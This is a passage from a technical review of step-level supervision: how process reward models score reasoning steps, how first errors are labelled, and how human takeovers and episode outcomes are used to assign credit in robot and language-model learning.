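A process reward model gives five scores to a five-step solution, but ranking two solutions requires a single score for each. Researchers have used the lowest step score, the score of the last step, or the product of all the step scores. In the following example, every step of solution A scores slightly low, while solution B has one step with a low score.

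| Rule | A: 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | B: 0.98, 0.98, 0.60, 0.98, 0.98 | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.33 | 0.55 | B |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.60 | A |
| Last step | 0.80 | 0.98 | B |

The product is the model's probability of "no error" in the formula above. If each 0.80 means an independent one-in-five chance of a mistake, A probably contains one, and B should rank higher, as it does under the product. But if the five scores all reflect the same doubt, such as an unfamiliar notation, multiplying them counts that doubt five times. The product also falls as solutions get longer, so twenty steps at 0.98 give 0.67, and forty give 0.45.

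The last-step rule can miss an error in the middle. If B's third step scored 0.05, the product and the minimum would both favour A, but the last-step rule would still choose B. The first-error objective does not directly train scores for steps after an error, so a low score at step 3 may not carry over to step 5.

In practice, it has mattered little how step scores are turned into a score for the whole solution. When Lightman and colleagues used their reward model to pick solutions, the chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of problems with the product of the step scores and 77.6% with the minimum. When they treated neutral steps as errors, the minimum did slightly better. Gadetsky and colleagues found that the last step's score did marginally better than the product for their model.

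### Process and outcome supervision in 2023

Lightman and colleagues tested whether step labels produce a better reward model than outcome labels, which depend only on the final answer. They had a fixed model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH dataset. For each problem, each reward model chose the solution it scored highest, and a program checked the answer. They report that the model trained on PRM800K's step labels chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on outcome labels. Choosing the most common answer, without a reward model, gave 69.6%.

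The process reward model also did better on 234 questions from new science and mathematics exams. With 100 solutions to choose from, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for picking the most common answer.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the marks, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The outcome model had about ten times as much data, sampled at random, while the process model had the solutions selected to fool it. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with smaller models, in which the large process reward model took the place of the annotators. For the same set of solutions, they produced

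- step labels up to the first error, according to the large model
- one label per solution, "correct" only if the large model accepted every step
- one label per solution, based on the final answer.

The step labels gave the best reward model at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The first two kinds of label come from the same judge, so the difference between their results is due to the location of the error. This is good evidence that accurate locations help, but weaker evidence about locations marked by people, because a network's mistakes are probably more regular than those of a crowd of annotators. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found little difference in final accuracy on grade-school problems, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to the smaller amount of step supervision in that work.

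Their reward model still accepted some plausible mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The solution counts five ways for the bags to end up with the same contents, one per colour. There are ten, since Bob can return either of two balls of the matching colour. The reward model gave the incorrect step a good score.

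Lightman and colleagues also used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions. They didn't use them to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results don't show what happens when a model learns to raise its step scores.

### How well can models find the first error?

ProcessBench tests error location directly. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve language models to problems ranging from grade school to mathematical Olympiads. A system must name the earliest wrong step or answer that there is none. Its score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on wrong solutions, $a_w$, and on correct ones, $a_c$:

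$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_w\,a_c}{a_w + a_c}.$$

A system that always answers "no error" has $a_c = 100\%$ and $a_w = 0$, so it scores 0.

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. General language models that were only told to criticise the solution did better. GPT-4o scored 61.9, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9. Zheng and colleagues also found errors in 3.5% of the solutions that reached the correct answer to grade-school problems, and in 51.8% of those for the hardest set. Under outcome labels, all these solutions count as correct, so the labels become less reliable as problems get harder.

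Pandit and colleagues showed in 2025 that those ProcessBench scores were a poor guide to performance on harder material. For Hard2Verify, mathematicians spent over 500 hours checking 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent Olympiad-level problems, most of which asked for a proof or another open-ended answer. The process reward model with the best ProcessBench score fell from 78.3 on that benchmark to 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Weak checkers failed mainly because they accepted nearly every step.

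GPT-5 did best at finding the first error on Hard2Verify, with a score of 69.7. It scored 89.5 when it only had to judge whether a solution contained an error. It often detected that a solution was wrong but identified the wrong line.

In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the same gap after asking several language models to find the first error in 350 Olympiad-style proofs. GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether there was an error in 88.3% of the proofs, but gave exactly the right answer for 72.3%. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 89.1% and 71.7%.

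FaithSieve improves on this by checking parts of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify a proof. It splits each written step into smaller inferences and picks out suspicious ones. It translates each suspicious inference into a Lean statement and tries to prove or refute it. A separate check compares the translation with the original, because a valid proof of a slightly different statement is no evidence about the written step. FaithSieve outputs the earliest step with reliable evidence of an error.

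With GPT-5.4 as its language model, FaithSieve was exactly right on 81.4% of the 350 proofs and right about the presence of an error on 93.7%. In 43 of the 65 proofs it got wrong, it correctly reported an error but put it at the wrong step. Accuracy fell to 70.9% when Wang, Wu and colleagues relaxed the comparison between the translation and the original, and to 60.9% when they removed the smaller inferences. Both figures are lower than GPT-5.4's accuracy by itself. The proofs came from GPT-4o, a much older model, so their errors may be easier to find than those of current systems.

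Checking a proof repeatedly can help judge it as a whole, but doesn't help much with locating the error. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a checker that reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. The checker outperformed GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting on held-out proofs. However, a proof can fail each reading because of a different line, and a process reward model needs one line to train on.

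### First-error labels without annotators

When errors are hard to locate, researchers can insert them at known positions. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start with a chain of logical steps that a symbolic prover has verified. They corrupt one step, recompute everything after it and use the prover to confirm that the corrupted step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. In a correct chain, for example, "the cup is wet" might imply that the cup is slippery, which implies that the robot needs two hands. If the second step is changed to say that the cup isn't slippery, the recomputed chain ends with the robot using one hand. A language model then rewrites both chains as ordinary prose, and the label for the first error is exact because the researchers chose its position.

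Chi and Wang trained reward models on these chains and used them to pick the best of eight answers to logic questions. When a Qwen model generated the answers, their reward model averaged 0.615 over seven benchmarks, compared with 0.601 for a publicly released mathematical reward model trained on PRM800K. This test favours the model trained on inserted errors, because the human labels in PRM800K concern mathematics. ProcessBench favours the PRM800K model instead. There, training on 20,000 synthetic examples raised a Llama model's score from 4.1 to 19.2, while the PRM800K model, which also started from a base trained for mathematics, scored 56.5.

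Inserted errors may also differ from errors models make naturally, as Pandit and colleagues point out about an earlier benchmark. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may not cover the range of real mistakes.

Gadetsky and colleagues use natural solutions and get the labels from a language model's probabilities. They take a solution and a candidate position for the first error, write a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after the candidate, and measure the probability the language model assigns to these signs. If a minus after step 3 is much more likely than a minus anywhere else, step 3 is probably the first error. They score several solutions together, so that some can serve as context for scoring others. They then train a process reward model, called uPRM, to choose the positions with the highest joint score.

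uPRM can fail without human labels to correct it. Gadetsky and colleagues found that assigning the same error position to every solution could produce a very high joint score, whatever the solutions contained, so they had to add a correction. On ProcessBench, uPRM averages about 48, compared with about 37 when the same language model judges each solution separately.

They also used reward models to choose the best of eight solutions on three mathematical benchmarks. The table combines these results with ProcessBench scores for the same models.

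| Reward model | Source of step labels | ProcessBench F1 | Correct answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People | 56.5 | 60.4% |
| uPRM | A language model's probabilities | 48 | 60.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | Estimated from rollouts | 31.5 | 60.4% |

The last column supports the conclusion of Gadetsky and colleagues that uPRM is competitive with models trained on human labels, but that column hardly separates good error finders from bad ones. Math-Shepherd, whose labels depend on how often continuations from a step reach the right answer, ties with the human-labelled model despite being much worse at locating errors. A perfect choice among the eight solutions would give 69.1%, so a better reward model had room to score higher. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends reporting step-level scores alongside answer accuracy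 because they measure different abilities.

Gadetsky and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a small language model for mathematics. With rewards from uPRM alone, it reached an average accuracy of 47.3% on the three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% when only the final answer was rewarded. An otherwise identical reward model trained on the human labels gave 45.8%, measured before the reinforcement learning collapsed. So uPRM, which was trained without human labels, was at least as useful here, even though it isn't the best at finding errors.

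Other methods also replace annotators. *ScalePRM* (2025) has a language model check each solution up to 16 times and combines the results into step labels. *FreePRM* (2025) trains without step labels and reaches about 53 on ProcessBench, close to the PRM800K model's 56.5. Human labels are still better for locating errors in these comparisons, but it is becoming harder to show that this improves the final answers.

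### Errors that a later step repairs

The first-error convention has a drawback for models that check their own work. A model might write $5x = 6x - 7$ and correct this two lines later to $5x = 6x - 14$. The solution's first error is still line 5, and the product of its step scores stays low even if everything after the correction is right. Training on such scores could make a model less likely to try ideas it may later have to correct.

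Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, therefore let the score recover. Their model estimates two probabilities at each step. The break probability $\alpha_t$ is the chance that the step spoils a valid solution, and the repair probability $\beta_t$ is the chance that it fixes an invalid one. If $p_t$ is the probability that the solution contains no unresolved error after step $t$, then

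$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1 - \alpha_t) + (1 - p_{t-1})\,\beta_t.$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.95 before the bad line, and the bad line has $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Then $p$ falls to 0.10. If the next line corrects the mistake, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.9$, $p$ rises to about 0.9.

A model can't learn the repair probability directly from PRM800K, because its annotators stopped before any repair could happen. Gan and colleagues combine a fifth of PRM800K's labels with a larger number of solutions labelled only by their outcome. If a solution contains an apparent error but ends correctly, training can raise the repair probability at some step between the error and the end. They report average improvements of 5.6% over Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, an existing process reward model, when searching for solutions, and 2.1% in reinforcement learning. Their system also has a newer base model and different training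 data, so these figures don't isolate the benefit of modelling repairs.

### Marks on passages

Annotators can keep marking passages after the first error, because a summary can get a date wrong in its second sentence and still have a useful fourth paragraph. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, by Wu and colleagues (2023), turned such marks into localised rewards with several objectives. In the dataset that CH-Wang and colleagues published in December 2025, the marks guide revisions and are never turned into a reward.

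Annotators read pairs of long answers written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They highlighted an average of 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked passages per answer, gave reasons, and chose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than choosing an answer without marking anything, evidently because most of the time went into reading.

The language model corrects the disliked passages one at a time, so an answer with four of them becomes a chain of five versions and gives four comparisons. A pair of answers yields about ten comparisons, whereas an ordinary preference yields one. The comparisons are also more specific, because neighbouring versions differ mainly in the passage that the annotator disliked.

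CH-Wang and colleagues trained the Llama model on different kinds of comparison and had people judge the results. The scores are Elo ratings, so only the differences between them matter.

| Training data | Elo rating from human judges |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Ordinary preferences between two answers | 1465 |
| Original answer and the version with one passage corrected | 1525 |
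| Original answer and the fully corrected version | 1612 |
| Each version and the next one in the chain | 1634 |

The last row's lead of 169 points over ordinary preferences means winning about 73% of direct comparisons. This result comes from 263 human judgements, and the 95% interval for the lead is 4 to 247 points. When a language model judged many more comparisons, the lead was 253 points. The number of training pairs doesn't explain the gain, because the rating was still 1620 when CH-Wang and colleagues cut the chain data down to the same number of pairs as the other methods.

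It is less clear how much the human marks contributed, because the corrected versions also depend on the model's own rewriting. CH-Wang and colleagues didn't test a model that finds and rewrites the weak passages without human help, so some of the gain may come from rewriting alone. They also had to choose the training method carefully, because direct preference optimisation, a standard method for learning from preferences, could make the model degenerate badly when the two versions being compared were nearly identical.

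## What does a human takeover say about the steps before it?

A takeover marks a step while the episode is still running, whereas annotators of written solutions label finished work. Robotics researchers first used takeovers to collect better examples for robots to copy, and later used the timing of a takeover to judge the robot's earlier steps.

### Why copying an expert isn't enough

Imitation learning trains a policy on an expert's behaviour. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the policy learns to predict what the expert did in each recorded state. This works until the policy makes a mistake and reaches a state that the expert never visited. The recordings contain no example of what to do there, so another mistake becomes more likely.

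Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how fast such errors can add up. Let $J$ be the expected total cost of an episode with $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. If a policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, then

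$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon.$$

Over 100 steps, a policy that disagrees with the expert once in 1,000 steps could therefore lose up to 10 points more than the expert, whereas it would lose only 0.1 more if its errors were independent. In one of their experiments, with Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The policy that copied it often got stuck right against an obstacle because it had no examples of jumping from so close.

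Their algorithm, DAgger (dataset aggregation), lets the policy act and asks the expert what it should have done in the states it reached. It adds the answers to the training data, trains a new policy and repeats. The extra cost is then roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the policy's error rate in the states it visits and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert controls every later step. If the expert can quickly undo an error, $u$ is small. If nobody can undo it, as when a cup breaks, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than for behavioural cloning.

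In a kart-racing game, more laps of a human expert's driving didn't reduce how often the cloned policy fell off the track, because the laps were all alike. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, each with about 1,000 examples, the policy never fell off.

### Letting the person decide when to step in

DAgger is awkward for human experts because either the policy drives and the car doesn't respond to their steering, or control switches at random between them and the policy. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this feels like a lag in the controls and makes people overcorrect. In their human-gated version, the policy drives until the expert judges the situation unsafe. The expert then takes over, drives back to safety and returns control. The method adds only the expert's actions during takeovers to the training data.

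Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The policy trained with HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and one road departure, and the behavioural cloning policy had one collision and six departures. Kelly and colleagues warn that there were too few test drives for statistical significance. They also say that the method doesn't suit tasks in which people can't quickly recognise danger and react to it.

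A takeover provides two signals, the corrective actions and the moment the person chose to step in. HG-DAgger trains the policy only on the corrective actions, but it uses the moment to set a safety threshold. The policy consists of several networks, whose disagreement measures its uncertainty. Kelly and colleagues recorded this disagreement at every takeover and set the threshold to the average of the last quarter of the values. In simulation, the trained policy collided about 12 times as often when it started above the threshold as when it started below it. This suggests that the timing of takeovers helps identify where a policy is unsafe.

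### Treating a window of steps as bad

In the cup episode, the loose grip comes at step 12 and the slip at step 15. If the person takes over at step 17 and keeps control to the end, HG-DAgger learns only from the catch at steps 17 to 20 and ignores steps 1 to 16.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, also use the robot's own steps. They assume the person leaves the robot alone while its behaviour is good enough and takes over as soon as it isn't. They label a window of steps before the takeover as bad and all earlier steps as good enough. With a window of five steps, steps 12 to 16 of the cup episode are bad and steps 1 to 11 are good enough. With a window of four, the loose grip counts as good enough.

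The method learns a cost $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in state $s$, and the policy chooses the action with the lowest cost. The labels set three conditions:

| Steps | Condition | Loss if the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough | $Q(s,a) \le 0$ | $Q(s,a)$ |
| Bad | $Q(s,a) > 0$ | $-Q(s,a)$ |
| Under human control | The person's action costs less than any alternative $a'$ | Sum of $Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$ over the alternatives that cost less |

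No rule connects the cost of one step to the cost of the next, so this $Q$ is not a long-run value of the kind used in reinforcement learning. The length of the window determines which of the robot's steps are labelled bad, and a bad step outside the window is labelled good.

Spencer and colleagues tested the method with a human supervisor and a one-tenth-scale car that had to turn a sharp corner. They used a window of 15 steps in episodes of 50 to 70 steps. They based the window's length on the planning horizon of the car's controller, which was usually much longer than the supervisor's reaction time.

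| Training method | Human-controlled steps until the policy stopped colliding | All steps until then | Jerkiness of the final steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Still colliding after 1,680 | Still colliding after 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Spencer and colleagues | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |

The new method took longer than HG-DAgger to stop colliding, but it steered more smoothly afterwards. Spencer and colleagues explain that HG-DAgger learned mostly from abrupt recoveries, while their policy also learned from the smooth driving the supervisor didn't interrupt. This explanation is reasonable for their test, which used a single corner and a supervisor told to be as consistent as possible. HG-DAgger also kept slightly further from obstacles, at 0.44 metres on average compared with 0.40.

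### Weighting the steps to copy

A gentler way to use the moment is to change how strongly the policy copies each step. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) describes Sirius, a system that learns while a person supervises the robot's everyday work. It uses weighted behavioural cloning, which in general minimises

$$-\sum_t w_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The higher the weight $w_t$, the more strongly the policy copies step $t$. Sirius gives the steps just before a takeover their own weight, since the takeover is evidence that the person no longer trusted the robot. If these were steps 12 to 16 of the cup episode and their weight was low, the policy would hardly copy the loose grip. But even a weight of zero would only remove the loose grip from the data, so the policy would not learn from this loss that a loose grip is wrong.

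The takeover can also mark a difficult part of the task. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020), people tend to step in when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and return control once the robot is through. The method treats the takeover as an implicit reward and weights the examples accordingly. For the cup, this would emphasise the catch at steps 17 to 20, even though the difficult part was the grip.

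### Turning the takeover into a penalty

*RLIF* (2023) uses reinforcement learning and treats the decision to intervene as a negative reward, so the policy learns to avoid situations that lead to a takeover. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) assigns a reward of −1 to the action that triggers the takeover and 0 to all others. In the cup episode, the −1 goes to the robot's last action, at step 16.

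Reinforcement learning can still trace the problem back to the grip. Suppose the robot grips loosely half the time, a loose grip always leads to a takeover after step 16, and a firm grip never does. With a discount factor of 0.95, the long-run value of the loose grip is $-0.95^4 \approx -0.81$ and the firm grip's is 0. The average is about −0.41, so the loose grip has an advantage of about −0.41 and the firm grip about +0.41. If nothing the robot does at steps 13 to 16 can prevent the takeover, all actions at a given step have the same value, so their advantage is 0. The negative advantage therefore falls on step 12, although the person marked step 17. Learning this requires enough episodes with each grip, and takeovers must reliably follow loose grips.

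RLIF's main advantage over imitation is that it can work even when the person's corrective actions aren't good, but the person has to take over at the right moments. RLIF also needs a reinforcement learning algorithm that can learn from a mixture of the policy's actions and the person's, though an existing algorithm worked unmodified.

*Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) places the penalty one step later, at the first step under human control. It adds −10 to the ordinary driving reward at that step, the same penalty as for a collision. Later human-controlled steps get no penalty because the person has already replaced the unwanted behaviour. In the cup episode, only step 17 would get the −10.

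The action recorded at step 17 is the person's, so the penalty applies to the correction. A separate imitation loss still trains the policy to copy the correction. The value network learns that reaching the situation at step 17 is bad, and discounting passes part of the penalty back to the robot's earlier actions.

Wu and colleagues offer a proof that the penalty doesn't change which policy is best, as long as the person always takes over when the next state would be unacceptable. The proof uses the result by Ng, Harada and Russell about rewards of the form $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. Here $\Phi$ is $-10/\gamma$ in unacceptable states and 0 elsewhere, so entering an unacceptable state reduces the reward by 10. But the same formula would add $10/\gamma$, or about 10.5 points at their discount factor of 0.95, when the car leaves that state.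 Their reward omits this addition, so the penalty can favour a policy that needs fewer takeovers over one that does the task better. Wu and colleagues acknowledge a separate problem, that people's judgement varies with their condition and from person to person.

In simulated traffic, their full algorithm learned over 700% more efficiently than the best competitor on a left turn and over 120% more efficiently in congestion. The penalty can't explain this lead, because two of the competing algorithms also penalised takeovers. A separate test without the penalty showed that the penalty helped, but also that how the algorithm chose which human examples to replay had a crucial effect on final performance. To make the results repeatable, all the comparisons used a network trained to imitate human drivers.

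In another experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced a third of the corrective actions with random ones but kept the same rule for when to take over. Performance fell by 2.1% on average for a competing method that copied the corrections, and rose by 3.6% for one that only penalised takeovers. These changes are small, but they fit the idea that the timing of a takeover can be useful even when the corrections are poor. The experiment didn't test good corrections at badly chosen moments.

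### Predicting when someone will step in

Companies that test autonomous vehicles already record every disengagement, the moment when a human monitor switches the automation off. *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) trains a network to predict, from the robot's current observations, which actions will lead to a disengagement. The robot then plans actions to avoid one. In the cup episode, the network would learn to predict the disengagement at step 17 from the robot's earlier observations and actions. The method doesn't need the person's corrections.

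Kahn and colleagues report that their robot learned to navigate varied real sidewalks with obstacles such as parked bicycles and dense foliage, and did better than imitation learning and reinforcement learning. However, a late disengagement can be too far ahead for the network to predict. If the network predicted only four steps ahead, it would classify a loose grip at step 12 as safe, because the disengagement comes five steps later.

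The table shows what each method would do with the cup episode.

| Method | Steps 1–16, under robot control | Steps 17–20, under human control | Assumption about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger, Kelly and colleagues | No label | Actions to copy | Notices danger and reacts quickly |
| Spencer and colleagues, five-step window | 1–11 good enough, 12–16 bad | Actions to copy | Takes over as soon as behaviour stops being good enough |
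| Sirius, *Robot Learning on the Job* | Separate weight for the steps just before 17 | Actions to copy | Takes over after losing trust in the robot |
| *RLIF* | −1 at step 16, 0 before | 0 | Chooses informative moments, but need not act well |
| Wu and colleagues | Ordinary reward | Extra −10 at step 17, and actions to copy | Always takes over when the next state would be unacceptable |
| LaND, Kahn and colleagues | Evidence for predicting the disengagement | Not needed | Disengages when the robot is failing |

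### Does silence mean approval?

Most of these methods also learn from the stretches when the person does nothing. Spencer and colleagues explicitly label them good enough, and the two penalty methods do not penalise them. The reliability of this signal depends on how often the person catches an error. Suppose 10% of the robot's steps are bad, and the person never takes over at a good step.

| Chance that the person takes over at a bad step | Share of bad steps among those left alone |
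|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 0% | 10% |

When an attentive person doesn't step in, that is good evidence that the step is fine, provided they could have seen an error. A supervisor can't see the loose grip, so even a perfectly attentive one would have no reason to step in at steps 12 to 14, and the lack of a takeover is no evidence that those steps are fine.

People also sometimes fail to intervene when they can see the error. Zhu and colleagues found that human experts sometimes didn't react in time during data collection. At other times, an expert may have seen a mistake developing and waited to see whether the policy would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash.

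Zhu and colleagues model this with a threshold. Each step has a cost $c$, and the person takes over when the total over the last few steps exceeds a tolerance $\alpha$. Silence at step $t$ then means only that

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c(s_i, a_i) \le \alpha,$$

where $w$ sets how far back the person looks. Suppose the loose grip costs 3, the next two steps cost nothing, and the slip and each step of falling cost 3. A strict supervisor with $\alpha = 2$ would take over right after step 12. A distracted or trusting one with $\alpha = 8$ would wait until after step 16, when the total reaches 9. Both supervisors would use the same standard of good behaviour, but only the strict one's silence would mean that the robot had made no serious error.

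This model describes distraction and trust better than hidden errors. It assumes that the person notices the problem with the grip at step 12, but the problem becomes apparent only at step 15. Asking supervisors how attentive they were could help a learner interpret silence caused by distraction or trust, but even an honest answer wouldn't reveal that the grip was loose.

The methods also differ in whether a later takeover can change how earlier steps without a takeover are judged. In Spencer and colleagues' method, a step outside the window keeps its good label, at least in that episode. In RLIF, a step without a takeover gets a reward of 0, but its long-run value falls if takeovers tend to follow it. RLIF therefore handles errors that the person notices late better in principle. Neither method can learn about an error that never leads to a takeover, such as a loose grip on a cup that happens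 not to fall.

Spencer and colleagues tested inconsistent supervision in a racing game, with a trained network as the expert. The network often gave very different scores to states that looked alike, so it let some bad states pass and intervened in some good ones. Their method and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. HG-DAgger doesn't use silence, so false approval can't be the only reason they stopped. The first version of the work, *Learning from Interventions* (2020), had already noted that supervision still requires alertness and that the approach succeeds when the expert is consistent.

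Even a consistent and attentive person may have a narrow idea of when to intervene. Pronovost and colleagues show that only the best policy can avoid takeovers entirely if the expert steps in whenever the robot departs from the single best action. But if the expert reacts to just one bad action in one state, many policies can avoid takeovers, including some that never do the task. Someone who intervenes only to prevent damage therefore approves very little by staying silent, even if every takeover comes at the right moment.

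A person's silence is even harder to interpret when software does most of the intervening. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm with a second learned system that decides when to assist the policy and when to return control. Over five tasks, the average human intervention rate was 0.77%, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL, an earlier system that relies on a human operator. The success rate was 89.67%, compared with 83.67% for HIL-SERL. In such a system, the person may stay silent because the software has already stepped in, so silence is evidence about the policy only for the steps the policy controlled.

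## Can an algorithm find the critical moment from episode results alone?

An algorithm can often find the critical moment from episode results alone if there are enough episodes and their results are reliable. If a robot has carried a thousand cups and someone has recorded which ones fell, a network can learn that loose grips tend to come before falls, even if no supervisor noticed the grips. This makes episode results a low-effort alternative to human marks.

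### Crediting the step where the prediction changes

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train a network to predict an episode's total reward at every step, using only what has happened so far. If $g_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, the reward for that step is the change in the prediction:

$$r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}.$$

Suppose the robot has a grip-force sensor, and success is worth 1. The network predicts 0.9 up to step 11, 0.3 after the loose grip at step 12, and 0 after the slip at step 15. Step 12 then gets a reward of −0.6 and step 15 gets −0.3, although the person watching pressed the button at step 17. If the robot records only video and the grip looks normal, the prediction stays at 0.9 until the slip, and step 15 gets the whole −0.9. The algorithm can assign credit only to causes that appear in the recording, which may include some that a person can't see.

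An extra reward at the end corrects for prediction errors, so each episode's total still equals its real result. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that moving reward around like this leaves the best policy unchanged. The progress reward of Nie and colleagues also leaves it unchanged. With perfect predictions, the expected future reward after any step is zero, so the learner only has to average the immediate reward for each action.

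A network given the whole episode can predict failure from the last frame, where the cup is on the floor, without using information about the grip. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem. They reduce it by giving the network the changes between consecutive states, so that the final input doesn't summarise everything before it.

In the Atari game Bowling, where the reward came only at the end of the episode, RUDDER moved it to the actions that steered the ball into the pins. Compared with the same algorithm without redistribution, RUDDER learned faster on only 32 of 52 Atari games and had higher final scores on only 29. The gains were largest in games with long delays. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also warn that the network has trouble with very long sequences and that redistribution can introduce spurious rewards.

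*AutoPSV* (2024) applies a similar idea to written solutions. A network learns from final answers how likely a partial solution is to succeed, and the method marks the first error at the step where the network's confidence drops by more than a set threshold. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a method that instead gives every step an equal share of the episode's result, so it has to rely on averages over many episodes to separate good steps from bad ones.

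### Weighting the steps that matter most

When people only compare episodes, there is no recorded total to redistribute. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, change the usual preference formula so that some steps count for more than others:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t w_t^A r_t^A - \sum_t w_t^B r_t^B\Big).$$

The reward $r_t$ depends on everything up to step $t$, while the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment, including the steps after $t$. The weights in a segment add up to 1. The network learns both the rewards and the weights from preferences alone.

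Kim and colleagues provided the preferences themselves, 100 to 1,000 per task. On mazes that a simulated four-legged robot had to cross, policies trained with their method scored 49.4 on average, compared with 20.2 for an ordinary reward model and 58.8 for the benchmark's own reward. The gain was much smaller on robot manipulation, where their method scored 74.7 and the ordinary reward model scored 72.8.

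In Kim and colleagues' example segments, the weight rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. This suggests that the network can find critical moments, but they didn't compare the weights with human marks. The preference formula also doesn't separate weight from reward, because a weight of 0.5 on a reward of −2 has the same effect as a weight of 0.25 on a reward of −4. This matters because the policy trains on the reward $r_t$ without the weights.

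Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, get their weights from a network trained on a different task, predicting what happens next in an episode. Each earlier step is weighted by how much attention the network gives it. They assume that people judging an episode attend to the same steps. If a segment's predicted total is 10 and a step receives 30% of the attention, the target reward for that step is 3. An extra loss pulls the reward model towards these targets while it learns from preferences.

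On simulated robot tasks, the method recovered 15 to 20% more reward than earlier methods, and on some tasks it reached 80% success with half as many preferences. But a program generated the preferences from a hand-written reward, so the experiments don't test whether the network's attention resembles a person's. The targets also all have the same sign as the segment's total, so a slip that attracts a lot of attention in a mostly successful segment gets a large positive target, which training on the preferences has to correct.

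### Continuing from each step

A more direct test is to return to a step, continue from there many times and count how many of these continuations, called rollouts, succeed. Math-Shepherd (2024) made this a common way to label mathematical solutions, because a language model can continue from any line and a program can check the final answer.

Suppose a solution has four steps, and rollouts succeed at these rates:

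| Rollouts start after | Success rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.80 | |
| Step 2 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| Step 3 | 0.20 | −0.55 |
| Step 4 | 0.20 | 0 |

The large drop suggests that step 3 is the critical moment. The small drop at step 2 is probably chance, because with eight rollouts each rate has a standard error of about 0.15. The rate is also low at step 4, but that step did not lower it further.

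Instead of the drop, researchers sometimes use the success rate itself as a step's label (a soft label), or count a step as correct if even one rollout reaches the right answer (a hard label). Hard labels would usually miss the error here, because the chance that all eight rollouts after step 3 fail is only $0.8^8$, or about 17%.

Rollouts can also require a lot of computation. At eight rollouts per step, a dataset with a million steps needs eight million. OmegaPRM (2024) reduces the number with a binary search. If rollouts from the middle of a solution succeed, it looks for the first error in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. For 20 steps, this means testing at most five positions. Rollouts are harder on real robots, because someone would have to recreate the loose grip before each one.

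### Errors that depend on the model

The success rate depends on both the step and the model that continues the solution. The next table shows how three models might continue the same four-step solution, whose first error is at step 3.

| Model that continues | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | Step with the largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the solution as written | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3 |
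| Notices and repairs errors | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 3, but hard to tell from chance |
| Too weak for the problem | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The second model usually recovers from the wrong step, so its results don't reveal the error. The weak model's results make step 2 look wrong, even though it is correct, because it leads to a calculation that the model can't do.

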